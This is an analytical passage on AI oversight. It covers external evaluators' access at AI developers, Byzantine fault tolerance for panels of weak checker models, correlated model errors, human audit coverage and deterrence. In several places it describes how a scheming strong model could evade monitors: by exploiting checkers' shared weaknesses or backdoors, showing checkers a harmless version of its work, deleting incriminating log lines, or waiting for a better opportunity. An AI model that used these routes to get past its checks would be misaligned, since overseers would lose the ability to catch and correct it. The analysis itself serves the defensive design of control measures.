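Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are closer to what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions,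 which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

In November, METR published a study, begun before the September commitment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can therefore accept the conclusions only if they trust METR's judgement.

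In principle, a developer could protect some of its secrets with a zero-knowledge proof instead of redactions. The proof could show that the developer trained a model by a fixed procedure on data with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the data. But no such proof could show that the model is loyal, because loyalty has no exact definition.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

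| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with restrictions on which staff they can speak to |
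| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to an argument from training history, because the first claim it will test is that training did not encourage subversion. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them, but it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

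Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that evaluators' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

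In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but agrees that they don't fulfil the pledge. He adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's assessment covers only the largest run, so outsiders won't learn from it whether a smaller model can be trusted as a checker.

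## Whether several weak models count as several trusted parties

Operators who can't be sure of one weak model could run three or five and compare their verdicts. Engineers have long used this approach to make computer systems reliable. A bank, for example, can keep its accounts on several machines, called replicas, so that the service survives if some crash or are hacked. Engineers can calculate how many replicas are needed to tolerate a given number of faulty ones, but they have to assume a limit on how many fail at once.

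### Outvoting a liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) poses the basic problem as a story about an army. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to each of his lieutenants by messenger. The commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

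A commander and two lieutenants can't guarantee this if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Alice to attack, but Bob tells her he was ordered to retreat. Alice can't tell whether Bob is lying or the commander gave them different orders. If Bob is lying, the commander is loyal and she has to attack, so she must attack whenever the commander tells her to. By the same reasoning, Bob must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, so a treacherous commander can make Alice attack while Bob retreats.

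Adding a third lieutenant, Dave, solves the problem. The lieutenants tell each other what orders they received, and each follows the majority of the three orders they have heard.

- **If Dave is the liar:** The commander tells everyone to attack. Alice hears "attack" from the commander and from Bob, so she attacks whatever Dave says. Bob does the same.
- **If the commander is the liar:** He tells Alice and Bob to attack and Dave to retreat. The lieutenants report this honestly, so each of them counts two votes for attack and one for retreat, and all three attack.

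Lamport and his co-authors proved that tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants, which means four for one traitor and seven for two. To see why six aren't enough for two traitors, suppose some method worked for six. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six participants. One traitor among the three would control only two participants, so the method would protect the other two generals. That is impossible, because tolerating even one traitor takes at least four generals.

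Unforgeable signatures remove this limit in the army story, because Bob can show Alice the commander's signed order. But the story also assumes that participants can detect a missing message. On a real network, a slow message looks the same as one that nobody sent, and replicated services that must tolerate such delays still need 3f + 1 replicas even with signatures.

### Stopping a participant from telling two stories

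The lying commander equivocates, which means telling different participants different things. Suppose four replicas of a bank's ledger must agree on which payment comes first, and one replica may be faulty. The faulty one might never vote, so the others can't wait for more than three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas, and at least one of those is honest and won't vote to put two different payments first.

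With only three replicas, the bank can't wait for more than two votes, and two groups of two may share only the faulty replica. That replica can vote for one payment in one group and a different payment in the other.

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) prevented this by giving each replica a small trusted log. The replica can add entries to the log but can't change them, and the log signs a statement of what each position contains. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the trusted part to little more than a counter and a secret key. The device attaches a counter value to each message and never reuses a value. If a faulty replica sends Alice message 47 and Bob message 48, Bob can see that he has missed one.

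A later protocol, MinBFT, also uses a trusted counter. A faulty replica can still send a false message, but it can't equivocate by sending different messages to different recipients. This means it can't vote for two payments in the same position, so it no longer matters if two groups have only a faulty replica in common. The service then needs just 2f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faults, or three to tolerate one.

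Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dissecting BFT Consensus* that such designs rely too heavily on the trusted part. Their most serious objection concerns rollback, in which the owner of a machine restores the trusted part to an earlier state. Suppose a faulty replica has its counter sign payment A as number 1 and gets one honest replica to accept it. The faulty replica then resets the counter, has it sign payment B as number 1 and gets the other honest replica to accept B. The two honest replicas now have conflicting ledgers, although only one of the three replicas was faulty.

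They also found that a customer might never receive enough matching replies to be sure of a result, and that the designs handle requests one at a time when they could handle many at once. They recommend returning to 3f + 1 replicas and using the trusted part only to speed up the protocol. In their tests, this approach handled up to 185 percent more requests.

Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023), a group that includes some of MinBFT's designers, replied in *Vivisecting the Dissection*. They accept the problem with replies but say an extra message between replicas fixes it with little overhead. They reject the complaint about speed. On rollback, they point to a design that never saves its key or counter to disk, so a restarted device stops working and counts as one of the tolerated faults. This is a good answer for that design, but they acknowledge that several earlier designs largely ignored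 rollback. They also agree that any system in real use must make sure its trusted part has the properties the proof assumes.

### What counts as a fault in a panel of models

A panel of weak models avoids some of these difficulties because the operators run all the models and read every verdict themselves. The models don't have to reach agreement over a network, so a panel of three can outvote one bad member without special hardware. If a single rejection is enough to stop a piece of work, the operators need only one model to judge it correctly, much as a setup ceremony needs only one honest participant.

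The strong model could still show the checkers a harmless version of its work and run a different one. Operators can prevent this by taking a digital fingerprint of the work and blocking any version that the checkers haven't all read.

A limit on how many models fail at once is harder to justify than the same limit for replicas. A replica counts as faulty only if it has crashed or been corrupted, but a model on a panel also counts as faulty if it is loyal and misjudges the work. If well-disguised sabotage fools all three models on a panel, all three are faulty, and no voting rule will help.

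The theorems don't supply the limit on faults. Chun and colleagues note that designers deciding whether to use such a system have to explain why the number of faults will stay within that limit. Some of the same researchers observe in *Tiered Fault Tolerance for Long-Term Integrity*, a paper on archives meant to last for many years, that services running that long inevitably exceed their fault limits.

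Models can fail together for many reasons. Three copies of one model have the same weaknesses and backdoors, so they are hardly more useful than one copy. Different models may have learned from the same web pages, including poisoned ones, or inherited a trait from the same teacher model. Even if the models are unrelated, operators could wrongly trust all of them if they used the same faulty test to conclude that each was too weak to scheme.

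### Three checkers that each miss a fifth

Suppose three checkers each miss 20 percent of bad work, and one rejection is enough to stop it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of the bad work gets past all three. If they always miss the same cases, 20 percent gets past, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Now suppose that 30 percent of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a trick that none of them understands. All three then miss the same 6 percent of bad work (0.3 × 20). Each checker also misses another 14 percent, which is about 14.9 percent of the remaining 94 percent. If these other misses are independent, all three checkers miss the same work in a further 0.94 × 0.149³, or about 0.3 percent, of cases. The panel therefore misses about 6.3 percent of bad work, nearly eight times as much as the independent panel.

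| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses have a shared cause | All miss, if identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 6.0% | 20% |

Extra checkers are still worth having, since using three instead of one cuts misses from 20 percent to 6.3 percent. But no number of checkers that share this weakness can cut misses below 6 percent.

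Error rates also depend on how many objections it takes to reject work. If operators require at least two of the three checkers to object, even independent checkers let through 10.4 percent of bad work. Rejecting work after one objection is safer but produces more false alarms. If each checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of good work, three independent checkers together reject about 14 percent of it.

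A scheming strong model could worsen all these figures by targeting the checkers' shared weakness. If half of its harmful outputs exploited that weakness, about half would get past all three checkers, and adding a fourth checker of the same kind would barely help.

### How often models err together

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of shared mistakes called CAPA in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

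CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike. Two of the checkers with the 30 percent shared cause would give the same verdict on about 76.2 percent of bad work. Independent checkers would do so on 68 percent, because both would be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. The CAPA for the pair with the shared cause is therefore (0.762 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.26. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in its answers.

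Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models answering multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41. The preference persisted for all nine judges after they controlled for accuracy. Operators therefore have reason to choose checkers that differ from the strong model as well as from one another.

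*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so an operator who relied on company names would have counted them as independent checkers.

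Newer studies also find strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors, although including weaker models can also reduce a vote's accuracy.

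At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which is encouraging for operators who stop work after a single objection. But if the models' errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong together on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time. They were actually all wrong on about one in 60. Some of those could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model that answered correctly look wrong.

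*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the three models' errors are similar in size, averaging their forecasts reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts would. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. But the human figures come from earlier research, whose questions may have been easier or harder. Some shared error is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

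All these studies use exam questions or forecasts, so their percentages can't simply replace the 30 percent in the three-checker example. Agreement on a wrong answer is also less informative when there are only two possible verdicts, because two checkers that both misjudge a piece of sabotage must both have approved it. Operators need to know how often their checkers miss the same sabotage.

### Making checkers more independent

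Operators can start by choosing models from different developers, with different base models, training data and teachers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this helps only a little. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Both effects are small compared with the 29-point gap between the observed agreement of 42 percent and the 13 percent expected by chance. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis also suggests that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes differ from those of other models.

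Weak models may have an advantage here, since their mistakes tend to be less alike than those of more capable models. But they also make more mistakes, so a varied panel of very weak models could still miss more than a uniform panel of better ones.

Giving the checkers different jobs might help more than changing the supplier. One model could read the strong model's code, another could examine a record of what the code did when it ran, and an ordinary program could check that the code changed only permitted files. A misleading comment in the code might fool the first model without affecting the other two checks. But each checker sees only some kinds of evidence, so operators can't assume that any one of them would catch a given problem. Variety also costs money. Bessani and colleagues make the same point about replicas, which must differ from one another to fail independently. They note that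 suitable alternatives are limited in number and expensive to maintain.

Operators can measure independence by giving all the checkers the same planted examples of bad work. If three checkers each miss 20 percent of 1,000 examples and their misses are independent, about 8 examples should get past all three. If 30 percent of each checker's misses have a cause common to all three, about 63 should, a difference too large to be chance.

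A high count may only mean that some examples are hard for any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to adjust for this. It runs each model several times, pairs the answers of two models, and takes the pairs in which at least one answer is wrong. It then measures the share of those pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, and compares it with an estimate based on the two models' error rates and on how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. Agreement above the estimate suggests that the two models have something in common beyond difficulty with the same questions.

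To imitate a scheming model, testers can search for examples of bad work that fool one checker and then show them to the others. If the other checkers miss about 20 percent of these examples, the same rate as for ordinary bad work, they mostly don't share the first checker's weaknesses. If they miss 80 percent, a strong model that learns to deceive one checker will usually deceive them all.

Such tests measure independence only for the kinds of bad work testers think to include, and they are least useful for disloyalty. Three models with the same backdoor could make independent mistakes on every planted example and still all approve any work that contains the trigger.

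## Human auditing as the second trusted part

A backdoor shared by every model on a panel has no effect on a human reviewer. People may also make different mistakes from models, and employers have long used references, contracts and the threat of prosecution to guard against disloyalty. These methods sometimes fail, as they did for the intelligence agency in Anderson's airport story. The human auditor is therefore a second trusted party. If she is careless or takes a bribe, she can let through harmful work that the weak model correctly flagged.

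There are far too few people to review everything AI agents do. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out, more than a billion that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. Spending one minute on each of a billion actions would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. Anthropic blocked only about 21,000 actions, so 22 full-time reviewers could spend ten minutes on each. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that the company's monitoring systems flag potentially problematic activity for human review.

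### What a random audit can catch

The simplest way to choose what people read is at random. Suppose reviewers read a share a of all actions, and a reviewer who reads a bad action recognises it with probability h. The audit then catches any particular bad action with probability ah and misses it with probability 1 − ah. If the strong model takes k bad actions, the audit misses all of them with probability (1 − ah)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is

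1 − (1 − ah)^k.

The table gives this chance when reviewers recognise half of the bad actions they read.

| Bad actions | Reviewers read 1% | Reviewers read 10% | Reviewers read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 39% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 500 | 92% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Random audits work well against harm that a model has to repeat, such as stealing a little computing time every day. With 1 percent coverage, the model would take 200 bad actions on average before reviewers caught one, which may be tolerable if each does little damage. But a model that needs to leak a confidential file only once has a 99.5 percent chance of not being caught.

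Auditing even 1 percent of actions is an optimistic assumption at Anthropic's scale, because it would take over 1,000 people, each reading one action a minute. A team of 20 could audit about 0.02 percent, and would have an even chance of catching a bad action only if there were about 7,000 of them.

The formula also assumes that missing one bad action doesn't change a reviewer's chance of catching the next. Suppose instead that the reviewers have a 50 percent chance of understanding the model's trick, and that they always spot it if they understand it and otherwise never do. The chance of catching at least one of 500 bad actions then falls from 92 percent to about 50 percent, and reviewing more actions barely improves it.

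### How much people actually review

Code review gives some idea of what happens when AI produces more work than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output, measured in pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging them into the main code. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

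People reviewed 89 percent of pull requests before the increase and 68 percent by the end. The share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval leaves no evidence that anyone read the code, though someone may have. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Together, the figures for volume and coverage imply that roughly nine times more pull requests received no human review than before.

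He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which they call essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. They warn that these measures miss many defects and that a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once reviewers become more lenient. The revert rate is an even poorer guide to sabotage, because people undo a change only after they notice something wrong with it.

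This was one company, with no limit on its AI spending, but the pattern appears elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large sample from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did occur. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

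AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging.

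### How often reviewers notice

A reviewer can read a bad action and still miss what is wrong with it. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested this with 20 primary care doctors. The doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the drafts before sending them.

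Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, and that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. If that range applies to each error separately, the doctors' h was only 25 to 35 percent. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Three quarters of them had rated the drafts as safe.

The experiment was small, with only four errors and 20 doctors. The doctors were also trying to answer patients, and someone whose only job is to look for problems might do better. But expertise alone is not enough. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended that journals accept the papers. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), most developers failed to notice sabotage by an AI agent they were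 working with.

Human review can work well in some conditions. *For the record*, a survey of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. This is likely because the reviewer can compare the note with what the speaker said. A reviewer has no such original when a strong model submits a new program or research plan.

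The reviewer also needs time to check each item. In simulations covered by the same survey, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, a reviewer working full time gets through about 2,100 notes a month, compared with 9,600 actions at one a minute. Asking reviewers to read faster may increase *a* only by reducing *h*.

People can also use AI tools to investigate. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person worked with an automated auditing agent to examine five models. Together they identified all three that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour, and auditors have far more time to examine a whole model before release than to check one action among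 a billion.

### When the weak model chooses the cases

A weak trusted model can make the same reviewers much more effective by choosing what they read. Suppose the model sends 60 percent of bad actions to a reviewer, who still recognises half of those she reads. The chance of catching a single bad action is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, 60 times the 0.5 percent chance with a random 1 percent audit.

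Suppose a strong model takes a million actions, ten of which are bad, and reviewers have time to check 10,000. A random selection would probably include none of the ten. If the weak model makes the selection, the reviewers see six of the bad actions and catch three.

The audit now depends on both trusted parts. A perfect reviewer would raise the share of bad actions caught only to 60 percent, because she never sees the rest. If the strong model learned to disguise its work so that only 10 percent of bad actions reached her, the share caught would fall to 5 percent. An untrustworthy weak model could reduce it to zero by sending her 10,000 harmless actions, and she would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

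The calculation assumes that the weak model is equally likely to flag a bad action whether or not the reviewer would recognise it. If the model flags every bad action that the reviewer would recognise, the chance of catching one rises to 50 percent. If it misses as many of those as possible, the chance falls to 10 percent. Overlap helps because a bad action is caught only if the model flags it and the reviewer recognises it. This differs from a panel where one objection stops the work, whose members do best if they notice different things.

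Tests on scientific papers suggest that whether 60 percent is realistic depends heavily on the system. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, they caught 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the results don't show how many harmless passages a person would have to check along with the real errors.

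*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found an even wider range. Two systems designed to review machine learning papers caught less than 3 percent of planted errors, even in papers from their own field. On astrophysics papers, an AI reviewer from Stanford caught about 41 percent, and one called Skepthical caught about 71 percent. The strongest systems caught more than half of even the subtle errors.

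An operator may get worse results from a weak trusted model, because the leading models in these tests are the kind that operators might class as untrusted. Also, no one designed the planted errors to fool a particular checker, as a scheming model would.

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. *For the record* notes that clinicians also find omissions hard to spot, because they must recognise what isn't there. A strong model could therefore get past the weak model by deleting an incriminating line from a log, and a person who read the same log in a random audit might also miss the deletion.

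### Catching a cheat half the time

Cryptographers also use checks that sometimes miss cheating. They traditionally design protocols against either a semi-honest adversary, who follows the instructions but tries to learn more than she should, or a malicious one, who may do anything. Protection against malicious adversaries is inefficient. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed an intermediate model for participants who are willing to cheat but don't want to be caught, such as companies with reputations to protect.

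Their definition requires that if a participant cheats, the others detect it with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. Cheating may still succeed, but the designer can choose how risky to make it. If ε is ½ and a participant cheats in 1 percent of runs, her overall chance of detection per run must be at least 0.5 percent, because the others can't catch her in a run where she behaves honestly.

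Aumann and Lindell's protocol achieves this with a technique called cut-and-choose. In the ordinary version of Yao's circuit protocol, Alice prepares an encrypted circuit for Bob to run on their private inputs. Because it is encrypted, he can't see whether it computes the function they agreed on. Aumann and Lindell add a check:

1. Alice prepares two encrypted circuits and commits herself to the keys for her own inputs.
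2. Bob picks one circuit at random, and Alice opens it so that he can check how she built it.
3. If the circuit is wrong, Bob declares that Alice cheated. If it is right, they use the other one for the real computation.

If Alice has tampered with one circuit, Bob has a 50 percent chance of opening it. With ten circuits, he can open nine and leave one for the computation, which raises the chance to 90 percent. Opening circuits reveals nothing about Alice's fortune, because she hasn't yet sent the keys that represent it. The commitment in the first step prevents her from giving Bob correct keys for the circuits he opens and false ones for the circuit they use.

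With the two-circuit check, the weakest form of the protocol takes only about twice as much work and communication as Yao's semi-honest version. Goyal, Mohassel and Smith, in *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*, point out that cut-and-choose avoids resource-intensive zero-knowledge proofs.

A human audit resembles cut-and-choose in that the strong model must act before it knows which actions a person will read. But a strong model may predict what a weak model will flag, whereas Alice can't predict Bob's random choice. Aumann and Lindell reject a definition that would rely on honest participants to look for suspicious patterns in the messages, partly because a cheat who knew which patterns they were looking for could avoid them.

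Cut-and-choose also relies on an exact check of whether an opened circuit matches the agreed function. Bob therefore never misses a tampered circuit that he opens, and he practically never accuses an honest Alice. Aumann and Lindell insist on ruling out false accusations because otherwise a real cheater could blame a fault in the protocol.

Human audits lack both properties. In the example with a million actions, reviewers read 9,994 harmless actions and six bad ones. If they mistake 1 percent of the harmless actions for bad ones and catch half of the bad ones, they make about 100 false accusations and three correct ones. Even a correct accusation often doesn't show whether the model was scheming or made a mistake. Operators can get closer to Bob's position on narrow tasks, where a program can test the work exactly, but then they hardly need a human reviewer.

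### Whether detection would deter a model

The probability of detection in Aumann and Lindell's protocol, ε, doesn't depend on whether the cheat fears being caught, but it deters her only if she has enough to lose. Suppose she gains G if she gets away with cheating and loses L if someone catches her. On average, she loses by cheating if εL is greater than (1 − ε)G. With ten circuits, ε is 90 percent, so she should be deterred if L is more than a ninth of G. At the 30 percent detection rate for a selected audit, L has to be more than about 2.3 times G, and at the 0.5 percent rate for a random audit, it has to be more than 199 times G.

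These figures assume that a cheater who is caught gains nothing, as in the strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions. In the next strongest, she may learn the other parties' secrets even if they catch her. Reviewing an action before it happens differs from reviewing it afterwards in the same way. If the reviewer finds a leaked file the next day, the model has already achieved its aim, so at a 30 percent detection rate L has to be more than 3.3 times G.

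Operators who caught a scheming model could retrain it or withdraw it from use, leaving it fewer chances to pursue its aims. Catching one copy would also give them reason to distrust the others, since all copies have the same weights. A scheming model that cared about its long-term prospects might therefore avoid small betrayals and wait for a better opportunity.

But a model that expects its developer to replace it within months may lose little by acting now. The threat is also weakest against a single severe act, because the model may gain so much from it, and success might even prevent operators from retraining the model. The threat doesn't deter a model that causes harm by mistake, because that model isn't weighing risks.

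Operators who rely on deterrence therefore need to know how the model predicts they will respond. They also need to know the model's goals, which operators who rely on the incapacity argument do not.

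## What happens when the strong model outgrows its checker

A weak model that flags 60 percent of bad actions today may flag far fewer in a year if the strong model improves and the weak one doesn't. In some cryptographic proof systems, the verifier can stay the same forever, because a prover with a thousand times as many computers is no more likely to get a false claim accepted.

### Checking a prover of any strength

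Suppose a client asks a server to multiply two matrices, A and B, which are square grids of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers. The ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. The server returns a grid C and claims that it is the product. The client can check this with a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977:

1. She tosses a coin 10,000 times and writes down the results as a list r of zeros and ones.
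2. She multiplies B by r, which gives a new list, and then multiplies A by that list.
3. She multiplies C by r. If the result differs from the list in step 2, C is wrong.

Multiplying a grid by a list takes 100 million multiplications. Each round does this three times, so twenty rounds take 6 billion multiplications, less than 1 percent of the number needed to compute the product.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the server returns C with rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). If r is (0, 1), the client gets (6, 12) from A and B but (6, 13) from C, so she rejects the answer. If r is (1, 0), she gets (4, 10) both ways and misses the error. Two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

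If C contains an error, at least half of all lists reveal it, however large the grid. The lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the entry for a column of C that contains a wrong number. Changing that entry changes the result from C by the wrong amount, so at least one list in each pair reveals the error. A wrong answer therefore passes 20 independent rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

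This limit applies to every wrong answer, provided that the server sends C before the client randomly picks r. A server that knew r could choose an error that r doesn't expose.

A verifier can check much harder claims by asking the prover questions. Suppose the prover claims to have added up the values of a formula for every way of setting its 50 variables to 0 or 1. The verifier can't repeat the work, because there are more than a quadrillion combinations, but can use the sum-check protocol. The protocol also works on a formula with two variables, such as x + y + 2xy, whose four values, 0, 1, 1 and 4, add up to 6. Suppose the prover claims the total is 7.

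1. The verifier asks for an expression in x alone that covers both values of y. The true expression is 4x + 1, which gives 1 and 5 when x is 0 and 1. Those add up to 6, so sending it would expose the lie. The prover sends 5x + 1, which gives 1 and 6.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10. The prover's expression gives 51, while the true one gives 41. She now has to defend 51.
3. With x set to 10, the formula becomes 21y + 10, and its values for y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 41. The prover needs 51, so she lies again and sends 31y + 10.
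4. The verifier picks 7 for y. The prover's expression gives 227. He puts 10 and 7 into the original formula himself, gets 157 and rejects the claim.

Each lie forces the prover to tell another about a simpler claim, until the verifier can check the last one himself. She escapes only if he happens to pick a number at which a false expression and the true one agree, and two different straight lines cross at most once. If he picks from two billion numbers, and no variable in the 50-variable formula appears to a higher power than the first, her chance of escaping is at most about one in 40 million. (In practice, he does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

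In 1990, Adi Shamir extended this technique to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Such problems include working out who can force a win in many board games that always end after a reasonable number of moves. These proofs are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so extra power can help her find true answers without helping her pass off false ones.

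### What a weak model can't borrow from these proofs

These proofs need an exact claim, such as "C is the product of A and B". Operators have no equally exact definition of a sound research plan or a harmless code change, so the verifier has no formula to test with random numbers.

A weak model acting as the checker can also be misled, because it reads the strong model's explanation and may believe it even when it is false. Freivalds' client checks C by arithmetic, so nothing the server writes about C can affect the result.

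In a consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are often in the judge's position when they use AI. It cites an experiment with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. It also notes that the formal guarantees against dishonest provers apply to setups where the human does something other than decide whether to accept one model's answer.

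*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) finds that filters weaker than the system they screen can face computational limits they can't overcome, so adding a simple filter around the strong model doesn't avoid these difficulties.

### How quickly a frozen checker falls behind

A checker has to stay too weak to scheme, so operators may have to keep the same one for years while the strong model improves. METR's time horizons give an idea of how large the gap could become. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

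METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. The second figure is about 270 times the first, or roughly eight doublings in three years. If horizons double every four months, a checker that matches the strong model today will have one-eighth of the strong model's horizon after a year and one sixty-fourth after two.

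The two figures come from different versions of the measurements. GPT-4's dates from January 2026, when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its method before publishing the figure for Claude Mythos Preview. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and even below that level the estimates are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

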